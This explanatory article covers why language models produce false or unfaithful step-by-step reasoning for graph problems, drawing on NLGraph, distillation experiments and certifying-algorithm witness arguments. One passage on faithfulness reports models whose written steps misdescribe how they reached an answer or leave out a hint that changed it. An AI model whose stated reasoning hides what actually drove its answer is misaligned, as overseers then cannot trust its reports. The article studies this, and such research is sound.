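# Why strong language models fail to write correct step-by-step reasoning even when given the right final answer

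## Graph problems, answers and written reasoning

Large language models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. A correct final answer does not show that this reasoning is correct or that the model used it to reach the answer. A model can write something false and still end on the right answer, or write a flawless derivation of an answer that it got some other way. Both can happen even when the prompt contains the right answer. Graph problems illustrate this well because small ones are easy to check by hand.

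### One small graph

A graph is a set of points, or nodes, with lines, or edges, joining some of them. Take one with six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, and six edges:

(0,1,4) (0,2,1) (1,2,2) (1,3,5) (2,3,8) (3,4,3)

The first two numbers in each triple are nodes, and the third is the weight of the edge between them, which could stand for a distance, a cost or a travel time. So an edge of weight 4 joins nodes 0 and 1. These edges run both ways, unlike those in a directed graph. Node 5 has no edges.

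A path is a sequence of edges leading from one node to another, and its length is the sum of their weights. Four paths lead from node 0 to node 4 without visiting any node twice. The paths 0-1-3-4 and 0-2-3-4 both have length 12, and 0-1-2-3-4 has length 17. The shortest is 0-2-1-3-4, with length 1 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 11. Its detour through node 1 avoids the heavy edge between nodes 2 and 3.

Four standard questions about graphs come up repeatedly in tests of language models:

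- Connectivity asks whether any path joins two given nodes (yes for 0 and 4, no for 0 and 5).
- Cycle detection asks whether some route leaves a node and comes back to it without using an edge twice (0-1-2-0 does).
- Shortest path asks for the path between two nodes with the smallest total weight.
- Maximum flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and asks how much can travel from one node to another at once (3 from node 0 to node 4, since everything has to squeeze through the last edge).

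### Turning a graph into text

A language model works with text and has "no native interface for graphs" (*Colorful Talks with Graphs*, 2026), so somebody has to write the graph down first. The triples above follow the notation of *GUNDAM* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model on graph problems. Its prompt explains what a triple means and then lists the graph's triples. Another option is to write a full phrase for every edge, such as "an edge between node 0 and node 1 with weight 4". *Lost-in-Distance* (2024) compares shorter formats, including one that lists each node's neighbours in a sentence ("node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2") and one that uses an arrow for each edge. A graph can also be written as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node. The first row for the example graph would be 0 4 1 0 0 0.

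Models do not handle all these descriptions of the same graph equally well. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) tested whether Google's PaLM 62B could list the neighbours of a node. The model was right 19.8% of the time when the prompt listed edges as pairs of nodes and 53.8% when the prompt grouped the edges by node, probably because grouping puts the relevant facts side by side. The effect is smaller in stronger models but still present. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same graphs in four formats, and accuracy on connectivity in sparse graphs (those with few edges) ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format. For o3-mini, the best model tested, the gap between the best and worst formats over the whole benchmark was only 2.8 points.

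A false statement in a model's steps about an edge may come from trouble reading the graph rather than trouble reasoning about it.

### The NLGraph benchmark

The questions above became standard tests for language models largely through NLGraph, a benchmark (a fixed collection of problems with known answers). *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with eight tasks. Four are described above. The others are ordering nodes to respect one-way constraints, pairing up nodes, finding a path that visits every node exactly once, and imitating the arithmetic of a graph neural network.

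A program generates each graph at random from a number of nodes, from 5 to 35, and, for most tasks, a probability that any two nodes share an edge. The experimenters vary both to change the difficulty. The standard version has 5,902 problems and the extended version has 29,370. The answer is yes for half of the connectivity and cycle questions and no for the rest, so guessing scores 50%.

The main model in the study was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Given a few worked examples with written steps, it averaged about 85% on connectivity. On shortest paths, it found an optimal path in 64% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones. These figures are dated, but the scoring rule is still common. On connectivity and cycle questions, only the yes-or-no answer counts. This measure, called final-answer accuracy, is the share of problems with a correct final answer, regardless of whether the written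 steps are correct.

One of the transcripts that Wang and colleagues printed shows how such a score can hide faulty reasoning. The question was whether a graph with eight nodes and the edges (1,7), (0,6), (1,3), (4,5), (1,0), (0,4), (0,2) and (7,2) contained a cycle. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly said yes, but the cycle it cited used two edges that the graph doesn't have, one between 6 and 4 and another between 5 and 7. GPT-4 found the real cycle, 1-7-2-0-1. On the cycle problem printed just before this one, GPT-3.5-turbo also said yes and cited two nonexistent edges, but that graph had no cycle. Two transcripts are limited evidence, but the model seems to have behaved the same way in both, even though one answer was scored as correct and the other as wrong.

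Wang and colleagues had a more systematic reason to doubt that right answers came from finding paths. A node with many edges appears often in the prompt and is also more likely to have a path to any other node, so a model could do well on connectivity problems by counting mentions. To test this, they made 120 problems in which the two nodes are at opposite ends of a long chain, so a path joins them but each appears only once in the prompt's list of edges. With worked examples and written steps, accuracy was 85% on ordinary problems and 41% on chains. Under one prompting method, accuracy was instead higher on chains, at 92.5%, but the answer to every chain problem is yes, so any bias towards yes would help. The drop under most of the other methods suggests that the model was relying at least partly on surface cues.

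### Two false explanations of a true answer

Back to the six-node graph, where the shortest path from 0 to 4 has length 11. Here are two invented explanations of that answer, each the kind of thing a model might write:

- "The shortest path is 0-1-3-4, and 4 + 5 + 3 = 11."
- "The shortest path is 0-2-3-4, and 1 + 7 + 3 = 11."

Both end on the right number and both are wrong. The first copies the weights correctly and then adds them up wrongly, since 4 + 5 + 3 is 12. The second adds correctly, but the edge between 2 and 3 has weight 8, so the true length is again 12. Setting them beside a correct explanation shows where each one breaks:

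| Steps | Edges exist | Weights match the graph | Sum is right | Path is the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-2-1-3-4, 1 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 11 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0-1-3-4, 4 + 5 + 3 = 11 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0-2-3-4, 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 | yes | no | yes | no |

A score based on the number 11 alone would treat all three rows the same. Nor are the errors far-fetched. In a seven-node problem from the NLGraph transcripts, GPT-4 added up the path 2-5-4-3 as 4 + 5 + 2, although the edge between 5 and 4 has weight 3. (Its final answer was wrong too: it gave a shortest length of 5 where a path of length 4 exists.)

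### Correct steps and faithful steps

Reasoning steps are correct if they are all true of the problem and together establish the answer. Anyone with the graph can check this by comparing the steps against it. Steps are faithful if they reflect what led the model to its answer, which cannot be determined from the text alone.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, spell out the second idea. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that were causally important to the output and correctly describes how they combined. It can leave out detail as long as it keeps the causes. They suggest a rough test for any single step, which is to replace it with its negation. If the model still gives the same answer, the step had no effect on that answer. They also list soundness, meaning logically proper reasoning, among their criteria, but do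 not strictly require it, because a model can itself reason badly. That seems right, since an explanation can faithfully report a mistake.

Steps can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, in which one component handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, a method that does give 95 but leaves out the lookup table.

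The second false explanation shows how steps can be faithful without being correct. Suppose the model misreads the weight of the edge between 2 and 3 as 7. With that weight, the path 0-2-3-4 has length 11 and no path is shorter, so the steps accurately report how the model reached its answer, which is right by luck. If instead the prompt stated the answer and the model wrote 7 to make the sum match it, the same steps would be both incorrect and unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from the text alone.

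Outside graphs, Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12 as 16 instead of 13. A few lines later it uses 13 and gets the correct perimeter, without mentioning the change. The written steps are incorrect, and they don't fully explain the answer, because following them literally would give a different number.

### Three ways a model can have the answer

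It is easy to say that a model "knew" the answer and still botched the explanation. The word covers three quite different situations.

In the first case, the prompt states the correct answer and asks for the reasoning. For example, it might say that the shortest path from 0 to 4 has length 11 and ask the model to explain why. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on graph problems in 2024, and *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares the same prompts with and without the correct answer. The main question here is whether the steps are correct. The model already has the answer, so a false step means that it did not, and perhaps could not, build a correct justification for it. Faithfulness is awkward to apply because the model may copy the answer and work backwards, or it may solve the problem from scratch and get the same result.

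A hint, by contrast, puts an answer in the prompt without presenting it as correct, for example by remarking that a friend got 11. The hint may be wrong, and the model is free to ignore it. Barez and colleagues give the example of inserting the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the triangle problem. A model might change its final answer to 32 without saying where the number came from. The main question with hints is whether the written steps are faithful, which requires them to mention the hint if it changed the answer. Faithfulness is harder to judge when the hint is correct, because the steps may all be true and still leave out that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

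In both situations, the prompt contains the answer before the model writes its steps. It matters a good deal whether the prompt presents this supplied answer as a fact or as a suggestion.

The remaining possibility is that the model reaches the answer unaided, as GPT-3.5-turbo did with the cycle. If its steps are false, we have to explain where the right answer came from, which is not in question when the prompt states it. The answer could come from luck, from a surface cue such as the number of times a node appears, or from sound computation that the model describes badly in its steps. Evidence about one of these situations does not necessarily apply to the others. A model that solves a problem easily may still write nonsense when a hint suggests a different answer.

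### Why graph problems suit the question

Studying why models write faulty reasoning even when given the right answer requires problems whose answers are known with certainty and whose steps can be checked. In most subjects, at least one of these is difficult. For graph problems, a program can do nearly all of the solving and checking.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* that small changes to a graph produce a vast supply of new problems, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Difficulty can be adjusted by changing the size of the graph. Most of the models they tested fell below 50% accuracy once graphs passed 120 nodes, and newer models still make mistakes on large graphs. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), with reasoning effort set low, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 79% of one set of counting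 questions about reachable nodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73%.

A program can also solve the problems. Xu and colleagues produced 105,600 examples this way, taking every answer from a standard algorithm with no human labelling. This is safe for textbook tasks but less so beyond them. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the solving programs for more elaborate graph tasks, and about 20% of those programs contained errors before people corrected them. They also found that strong models get close to perfect scores on small classical problems when allowed to write and run code, so a test of written reasoning has to make the model work in words.

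Graphs help most with checking the steps. For a claimed path, a program looks up each edge in the list, compares each weight and redoes the sum. These checks are enough to catch both false explanations of 11. To find out whether another path is shorter, the program has to solve the problem itself. The checks also depend on the model writing in a form that a program can parse, and loose English prose is harder to parse than a list of edges and sums.

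Such checks cannot measure faithfulness. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which scores reasoning step by step, treats the steps as "an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process". Studying that process requires looking inside the model or changing something in the prompt. For example, replacing an 11 supplied in the prompt with a 12 would show whether the final answer follows the supplied number, and whether the written steps mention this.

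## GPT-4 asked to explain known answers to graph problems

The claim that a strong model can have the right answer to a graph problem and still fail to write correct steps goes back to Ouyang and colleagues. They wanted to fine-tune a small open model on NLGraph problems, not to study explanations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, and they wanted each example to contain the reasoning as well as the answer. The answers were easy to get, but they still needed a source for the reasoning.

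Ouyang and colleagues took their reasoning steps from graph algorithms rather than rely on GPT-4 to fill in the steps between each question and its known answer. They made this choice because, they wrote, GPT-4 struggles to produce accurate reasoning paths (the written steps, not routes through a graph) even when given the correct answer. Their evidence for this claim is one row in a comparison of training sets.

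### Four versions of the training examples

The model they trained was Vicuna-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, built from Meta's Llama and conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. In experiments like this it is called the student, and whatever writes its training examples is the teacher. Ouyang and colleagues compared four kinds of example:

- the answer alone
- the answer with steps written by GPT-4
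- the answer with steps recorded from a graph algorithm as it solved the problem
- the answer with those recorded steps after a language model had reworded them

The six-node graph from the previous section shows how different such steps can be. A short explanation of its shortest path might read "0-2-1-3-4, and 1 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 11". This is correct but doesn't show how to find the route. A record of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, would show each step of the search. From node 0, node 2 is at distance 1 and node 1 at distance 4. The algorithm moves to node 2, the nearest, which lowers node 1's distance to 3 and puts node 3 at 9. It then moves to node 1, which lowers node 3's distance to 8, and then to node 3, which puts node 4 at 11. Each step follows from the earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a student can apply the same rule to a graph it has never seen.

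The fine-tuned students then answered 371 connectivity problems, 191 cycle problems and 64 shortest-path problems. The table gives their final-answer accuracy, with the number of correct answers that each percentage implies. The last row gives GPT-4's accuracy when it solved the problems itself.

| Training examples | Connectivity | Cycle | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 55.53% (206) | 55.50% (106) | 25.00% (16) |
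| Answers and GPT-4's steps | 87.33% (324) | 56.02% (107) | 12.50% (8) |
| Answers and algorithm steps | 91.11% (338) | 93.72% (179) | 37.50% (24) |
| Answers and reworded algorithm steps | 91.11% (338) | 94.76% (181) | 39.06% (25) |
| GPT-4 itself | 90.84% (337) | 59.16% (113) | 54.69% (35) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 96.61% for cycles in the fourth condition, but that is the score on the hard problems alone. The difference is less than two percentage points and does not affect the conclusions below.

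### How large the differences are

The result is clearest for cycles. Vicuna-7B, the student, got 107 of 191 problems right with GPT-4's steps and 106 with no steps, so it learned almost nothing from what GPT-4 wrote. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing (the 95% confidence interval for 107 of 191 is about 49% to 63%). With algorithm steps, the same student got 179 right, and that 72-problem gap is too large to be chance.

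The results for connectivity are quite different and don't fit the general claim well. With GPT-4's steps, the student went from 206 correct answers to 324. Steps generated by an algorithm added only 14 more, a difference that may be due to chance. If GPT-4 could not write accurate steps for known answers, we would still need to explain why its steps taught the student nearly as well as the algorithm's.

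The most striking result is in the shortest-path column, where GPT-4's steps seem to have done harm. The student with steps solved 8 of 64 problems, half as many as the 16 solved by the answers-only student. With so few problems, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 6% to 23%, and a score of 16 with about 16% to 37%. Because both students faced the same problems, it is fairer to compare only the problems that one solved and the other didn't. The totals limit how many of these there could be but don't give the exact number. If the answers-only student also solved all 8 of the problems the other student solved, they differ on 8 problems, all in the same direction, and two equally good students would differ that lopsidedly less than 1% of the time. If they solved no problems in common, the split is 16 to 8, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of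 the time. The harm could easily be real, but 64 problems are too few to establish it.

The gap between GPT-4's steps and algorithm steps is less likely to be due to chance. Even on the least favourable assumption about overlap, chance would give a split as uneven as 24 to 8 less than 1% of the time. Rewording made no clear difference, with scores in the three columns differing by zero, two and one problems. These comparisons account only for chance in the choice of test problems. Fine-tuning is also partly random, so a second run could shift every score a little.

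### Whether GPT-4 had the answers

These results are evidence about supplied answers only if GPT-4 had the answers when it wrote its steps. Ouyang and colleagues say it did when they explain why they turned to algorithms, but they don't repeat this in the section on the experiments. Their appendix includes the prompts for rewording algorithm steps but not the prompt that produced GPT-4's own steps. That prompt probably included the answer, but readers can't see how the answer was presented or whether GPT-4 was asked for a search, a proof or just an explanation.

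GPT-4's explanations helped the student least on the tasks where GPT-4 itself was least accurate. Compared with answers alone, they changed the student's score by about +32 points on connectivity, +0.5 on cycles and −12.5 on shortest paths, and GPT-4's own accuracy falls in the same order. This pattern is consistent with two possibilities and can't distinguish between them. GPT-4 may have had trouble following edges through a graph even when it knew the answer. Alternatively, the answer may have been missing from the prompt, in which case GPT-4 was writing up its own attempts. About 41% of those attempts fail on cycles, and a student could hardly learn to detect cycles from them.

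Three tasks are very little evidence for a pattern, and their scores are not directly comparable. An accuracy of 59% on a yes-or-no question is barely better than chance, but 55% on shortest paths is far better than chance, because a guessed route is almost always wrong. GPT-4 therefore beat guessing by much more on shortest paths than on cycles, yet its steps helped the student less on shortest paths.

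### What a student's score measures

Ouyang and colleagues assessed GPT-4's steps by how well a student model did after training on them. They did not grade the steps directly, though a short program could have caught many of the false statements.

There is a tradition of judging explanations this way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) sets it out as a formal measure. A teacher model answers some problems, and two students learn to predict its answers, one from the answers alone and the other from answers with explanations. At test time neither student sees any explanations. If A stands for how often a student agrees with the teacher on new problems, the value of the explanations is

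A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them).

This difference does not depend on whether the explanations are true. An explanation that helped a student predict the teacher's mistakes would score well. Ouyang and colleagues compare the student's answers with the correct ones rather than with GPT-4's, so their test measures how useful the steps are for teaching.

Such a measure can disagree with other ways of judging explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites a case in which a student-based evaluation and a study with human subjects gave significantly different results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared student-based scores with judge-based scores. The two ranked chains of thought fairly consistently, but agreed weakly or disagreed about explanations that fill in a template with the parts of the input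 that mattered most. The consistency on chains of thought is mildly reassuring, but both scores measure how well an explanation helps predict a model's answers, which an incorrect explanation can also do.

A more direct test needs steps whose correctness is known from the start. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built such steps for questions about short texts. Each example had two steps, one stating what type of question it was and one picking out the relevant facts. In one training set both steps were right. In another, the experimenters put in a wrong type and irrelevant facts. The final answer was always correct, so the second set is a deliberate version of what GPT-4 supposedly did by accident. The results, as percentages of correct final answers, were:

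| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events (CoTemp QA) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33 | 52.88 | 63.88 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65 | 39.55 | 45.58 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88 | 82.02 | 79.30 |
| Web search queries (MARCO) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories (bAbI) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.41 | 95.21 |
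| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.41 | 86.17 |

Student models trained on incorrect steps scored higher than those trained on correct steps in three of the seven comparisons, once by 11 points. Students trained on answers alone beat those trained on correct steps in five. The students also learned the errors with little loss of accuracy. On the questions about overlapping events, the Qwen student trained on incorrect steps named the right question type only 20% of the time but gave the right answer 64% of the time. Accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show which training set contained the false steps.

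Work on mathematics supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long solutions written by another model. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers raised it to 63.1%, and training on correct solutions with 70% of their digits replaced at random still raised it to 62.0%. (With every digit replaced, the model scored only 2.7%.) The order of the steps mattered more, since shuffling them all left the model at 56.1%, no better than before training.

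In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the wrong-answer experiment. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. Student models trained only on the wrong-answer solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on the right-answer ones. For one model trained on wrong answers, accuracy on the same problems it had seen answered wrongly rose from about 13% to 35%.

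This weakens the case against GPT-4's steps somewhat less than it first appears to. The students in the mathematics experiments were already fairly capable at mathematics, and long solutions may mainly have taught them to work at length and check themselves, which they could still learn from solutions with wrong digits. Likewise, in most of Bhambri and colleagues' comparisons the student did well from answers alone, so it hardly needed the steps. Vicuna-7B was at chance on cycles until it saw algorithm steps, which suggests that it was learning a new procedure, and errors in the demonstrations could do much more harm there. The cycle gap in the graph experiment, at 38 points, is also more than three times the largest gap between correct and incorrect steps in the table above. False steps therefore remain a plausible explanation of the cycle result, but Vicuna-7B's score cannot confirm it.

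### Other reasons the steps might teach badly

GPT-4's steps differed from the algorithm's in more than accuracy. An explanation can be entirely true and still teach poorly. For a graph with a cycle, "0-1-2-0 is a cycle" fully justifies the answer, but it doesn't show how to find a cycle. It also doesn't help with a graph that has none, where the student has to learn to search everywhere before concluding that there is no cycle. *GraphWiz* (2024), a project that trained models on graph problems, prints cases in which GPT-4 gave the correct answer with no reasoning path.

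A supplied answer could make this worse. A model told that the graph has a cycle can state that conclusion first and then justify it. A student model that learns this pattern has to answer yes or no before doing any reasoning, and at test time it isn't given the answer. Its accuracy would then stay near 50% even if every sentence in its training examples were true. Accuracy on the cycle task did stay roughly at that level.

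Incomplete steps can also be worse than none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites by imitating a teacher model. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks with the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% with no reasoning. Cutting each block of reasoning off at 500 characters lowered success to 31.0%, and cutting it off at 250 lowered it to 26.8%. These cuts removed reasoning without adding false statements. The shortest-path scores follow the same order, with full steps highest, no steps next, and partial or unhelpful steps lowest, so GPT-4's explanations may have failed there because they left things out.

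More text does not always help, though. In *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the intermediate states of graph algorithms and found that adding more detail about how the algorithm works to the prompts lowered accuracy. The way a teacher model presents its steps can also matter a great deal. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports an attempt to rewrite a model's reasoning so that it is useless for training a student model. After rewriting, one small student's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.9% to 13.6%.

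The fourth training condition rules out the simplest version of this objection, that GPT-4's steps failed merely because a language model had phrased them. The student learned as well from reworded algorithm steps, which read more like ordinary prose, as it did from the program's log. But the reworded steps kept the algorithm's content and order, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of accuracy in GPT-4's steps from the effects of their completeness, length or method. A fairer control would have been algorithm steps cut down to the length and style of GPT-4's explanations, or GPT-4's explanations with the false ones filtered out.

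### A result from early 2024

The experiment used gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in January 2024. Models have improved greatly on graph problems since then, so that version's difficulty with cycles in small graphs is little evidence of how newer models would perform.

Later studies have repeated parts of the experiment, and the finding that a small model can learn graph problems from an algorithm's steps has held up well. Taylor and colleagues found that training on such steps gave better final results than training on final outputs alone for most of the five algorithms they tried. The steps helped less with the kind of simple search used to test connectivity than with shortest paths, while Ouyang and colleagues' table shows the opposite order. The setups differ too much for this to count as a contradiction, partly because Taylor and colleagues gave their models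 the correct earlier steps when testing each new step.

Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, got stronger results by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on steps that a program wrote from templates. The model correctly said whether one node could reach another 98.2% or 99.6% of the time, depending on the search method, on directed graphs of 20 to 100 nodes, many of them far bigger than NLGraph's. None of the training sets in that comparison had steps written by a language model, so the comparison offers no evidence about how good such steps would have been.

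Later work treated the claim about GPT-4 as a working assumption. In *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work to state that models such as GPT-4o struggle to write accurate and complete solutions to large graph problems directly. They built about 849,000 worked examples by recording a program's intermediate results and having GPT-4o reword them. They then had GPT-4o check the rewording, because it could introduce errors. Taking the steps from a program is a sensible precaution, and an easy one when a program can supply them, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have written the steps if given the final answer.

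Nobody seems to have rerun the original comparison on graphs with a newer teacher. The closest experiment, in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026), used multiple-choice questions. The teacher was DeepSeek V4, a far stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2024, and the students had three to four billion parameters. For one training set, the teacher solved each question unaided, and all its solutions were kept, right or wrong. For the other, it received the correct option and had to write reasoning "as if you were solving the question from scratch", with natural uncertainty and self-correction. Students trained on the second set did worse, even though every example in it ended with the right answer.

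In a third condition, the teacher was given the correct option only when its own attempt had failed, and was asked to continue from that attempt to the right answer. When students could reason at length, those trained on these repaired solutions averaged 52.5%, compared with 51.6% for those trained on unaided solutions. This small advantage disappeared when students had to be briefer. Supplying the answer therefore did no harm when the teacher used it to correct its own earlier reasoning.

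This time the prompt is public. It asks the teacher to act out a search whose result it already knows, and the staged doubts may be poor training material even when every statement in them is true. Goncharov and colleagues, like Ouyang and colleagues, did not check the individual steps, so their result could also come from either false reasoning or true reasoning that is poor training material.

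## Why a correct answer supplies so little of the reasoning

The training experiment can't show whether GPT-4's steps were false or merely unhelpful. But there is a general reason to expect any solver to have trouble writing correct steps when given the final answer. Justifying an answer usually takes most of the work of finding it, and a short argument from the theory of computation shows that there is a limit to how much of that work a supplied answer can save.

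### What it takes to justify an answer

A witness is an object that lets a reader check an answer without solving the problem again. Each of these answers about the six-node graph has a short one:

| Answer | Witness | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes 0 and 4 are connected | The path 0-1-3-4 | All three edges are in the list |
| Nodes 0 and 5 are not connected | The set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | It contains 0 but not 5, and no edge leaves it |
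| The graph has a cycle | 0-1-2-0 | All three edges are in the list, with no repeats |
| The shortest path from 0 to 4 has length 11 | The path 0-2-1-3-4, plus distance labels 0, 3, 1, 8, 11 for nodes 0 to 4 | The path has length 11, and no edge violates the labels |

The witness for "not connected" works because any route from node 0 to node 5 would need an edge that leaves the set, and none of the six edges does. Reporting that several routes from node 0 failed to reach node 5 would not be enough, since another route might reach it. "No cycle" needs a similar witness. If we delete the edges 0-1 and 2-3, the remaining graph has no cycle, and one witness is the order 0, 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, in which every node has at most one neighbour before it. If there were a cycle, its last node in this order would have two neighbours before it.

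For the shortest path, the route 0-2-1-3-4 proves only that the shortest length is at most 11. The labels prove that it is at least 11. Each label is a claimed distance from node 0, and the labels at the two ends of an edge may not differ by more than the edge's weight:

| Edge | Labels at its ends | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0-2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-2 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
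| 1-3 | 3 and 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2-3 | 1 and 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 3-4 | 8 and 11 | 3 | 3 |

The label is 0 at node 0 and 11 at node 4, and no edge can raise the label by more than the edge's weight. The weights along any route from node 0 to node 4 therefore add up to at least 11.

By this standard, the one-line explanation "0-2-1-3-4, and 1 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 11" is true but incomplete, because it doesn't rule out a shorter route. With six nodes, one could list all four paths instead. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, while there is still only one label per node.

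### Algorithms that return a witness

Computer scientists call an algorithm certifying if it returns a witness with every answer. A separate program, the checker, takes the problem, the answer and the witness, and accepts only if the witness proves the answer correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys the field and reports more than a hundred such algorithms.

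Much of the early motivation for the idea came from a bug in LEDA, a popular library of graph algorithms. One of the library's programs tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any edges crossing. The published method behind the program was correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent the developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of the graph. They needed some days to find the mistake, and concluded that a program should prove its answers in a form that users can easily check.

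Checkers can have bugs too. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) tried to prove several of LEDA's checkers correct. They found that the checker for matchings (sets of edges that share no nodes) never checked that the edges were in the graph. It could have accepted an invented edge, the mistake GPT-3.5-turbo made in the NLGraph transcripts.

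McConnell and colleagues also give conditions for proving that a full set of distance labels is correct. The starting node has label 0, no edge gives a shorter distance to a node than its label, and every other node's label equals a neighbor's label plus the weight of the edge between them, as 8 + 3 = 11 does for node 4. If all weights are positive, meeting these conditions proves the labels correct, so the labels in the example prove the answer without the path. Following the edges that meet the last condition back from node 4 through 3, 1 and 2 to 0 recovers the path. If some weights are zero, incorrect labels can meet the conditions, because two nodes joined by a zero-weight edge can each satisfy the last condition using the other's label when both labels are too low.

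A bare yes or no is much less useful. McConnell and colleagues believe that the single bit returned by an ordinary program gives no additional information about the graph. In one sense that is plainly right, since the graph already determines the answer, but the bit could still save work.

### Guessing the answer

Suppose a method takes a graph problem and its correct answer, and always produces a valid witness within T steps. Someone who doesn't know the answer can use the same method. For a yes-or-no question, they run it once with "yes" and once with "no", stop each run after T steps, and check any output. The run with the right answer produces a witness that passes. The other run may produce nonsense or nothing, but its output can't pass because a false answer has no valid witness.

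If the question is whether nodes 0 and 5 are connected, the method might respond to the answer "connected" by returning the path 0-1-5, and the checker would find no edge between 1 and 5. Given "not connected", the method might return the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, which passes the check.

If each check takes C steps, the whole procedure takes at most 2(T + C). Let S be the number of steps that the best method needs to find a witness without the answer. Then

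S ≤ 2(T + C), so T ≥ S/2 − C.

When checking takes little work, a supplied yes or no can therefore cut the total work by at most about half. With k possible answers, the saving is at most a factor of k, and an answer of b bits has up to 2^b possible values. In the example, no shortest path can be longer than 23, the sum of all the weights, so there are at most 24 possible answers, including "no path". Supplying the 11 therefore saves at most a factor of 24. For a 20-bit answer, the limit is a factor of about a million, which is too large to be a useful limit.

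Answers to many related questions are far more useful than the answer to one. McConnell and colleagues describe how to find a witness of non-planarity using a program that only outputs whether a graph is planar. They remove the edges one at a time and leave each one out if the graph stays non-planar. The same method finds cycles. Going through the six edges of the example in order, we can drop 0-1 and 0-2 and still have a cycle, but we have to keep 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3, and we can drop 3-4. This leaves the cycle 1-2-3-1. Finding it took six yes-or-no answers, each about a different graph, whereas a prompt with a supplied answer contains only one.

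A version of the argument also applies to a model that succeeds only some of the time. If a model wrote valid witnesses for 90% of problems when given the right answer, anyone could prompt it with each possible answer, check the witnesses with a program, and solve about 90% of the problems without knowing any answers. GPT-4 got only 59% of the cycle questions right in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, so it would be somewhat surprising if it could reliably justify the right answers when given them. It would still be possible, because GPT-4 made only one attempt at each question and had no checker.

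### Where the argument stops

The argument works only if a witness can be checked quickly. If checking takes as long as solving the problem, C cancels the bound. The argument also requires a limit on running time, because a method given a wrong answer might search forever for a witness that doesn't exist. It applies to worst-case work, meaning the work on the hardest problems of a given size. On any particular graph, a method can happen to pick the right edge at every step.

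Some answers need little explanation because a reader can check them directly. This is the case when the question asks for a path through every node and the prompt supplies one. Such answers are also long, so the factor of 2^b is very large.

Knowing the numerical answer can narrow the search in practice. Someone who knows that the shortest length is 11 can abandon the route 0-1-2-3 when its length reaches 14, and can stop as soon as they find a path of length 11. The factor of 24 is compatible with this. But a search that stops there has found only half of the witness, because it relied on the supplied answer to rule out shorter paths.

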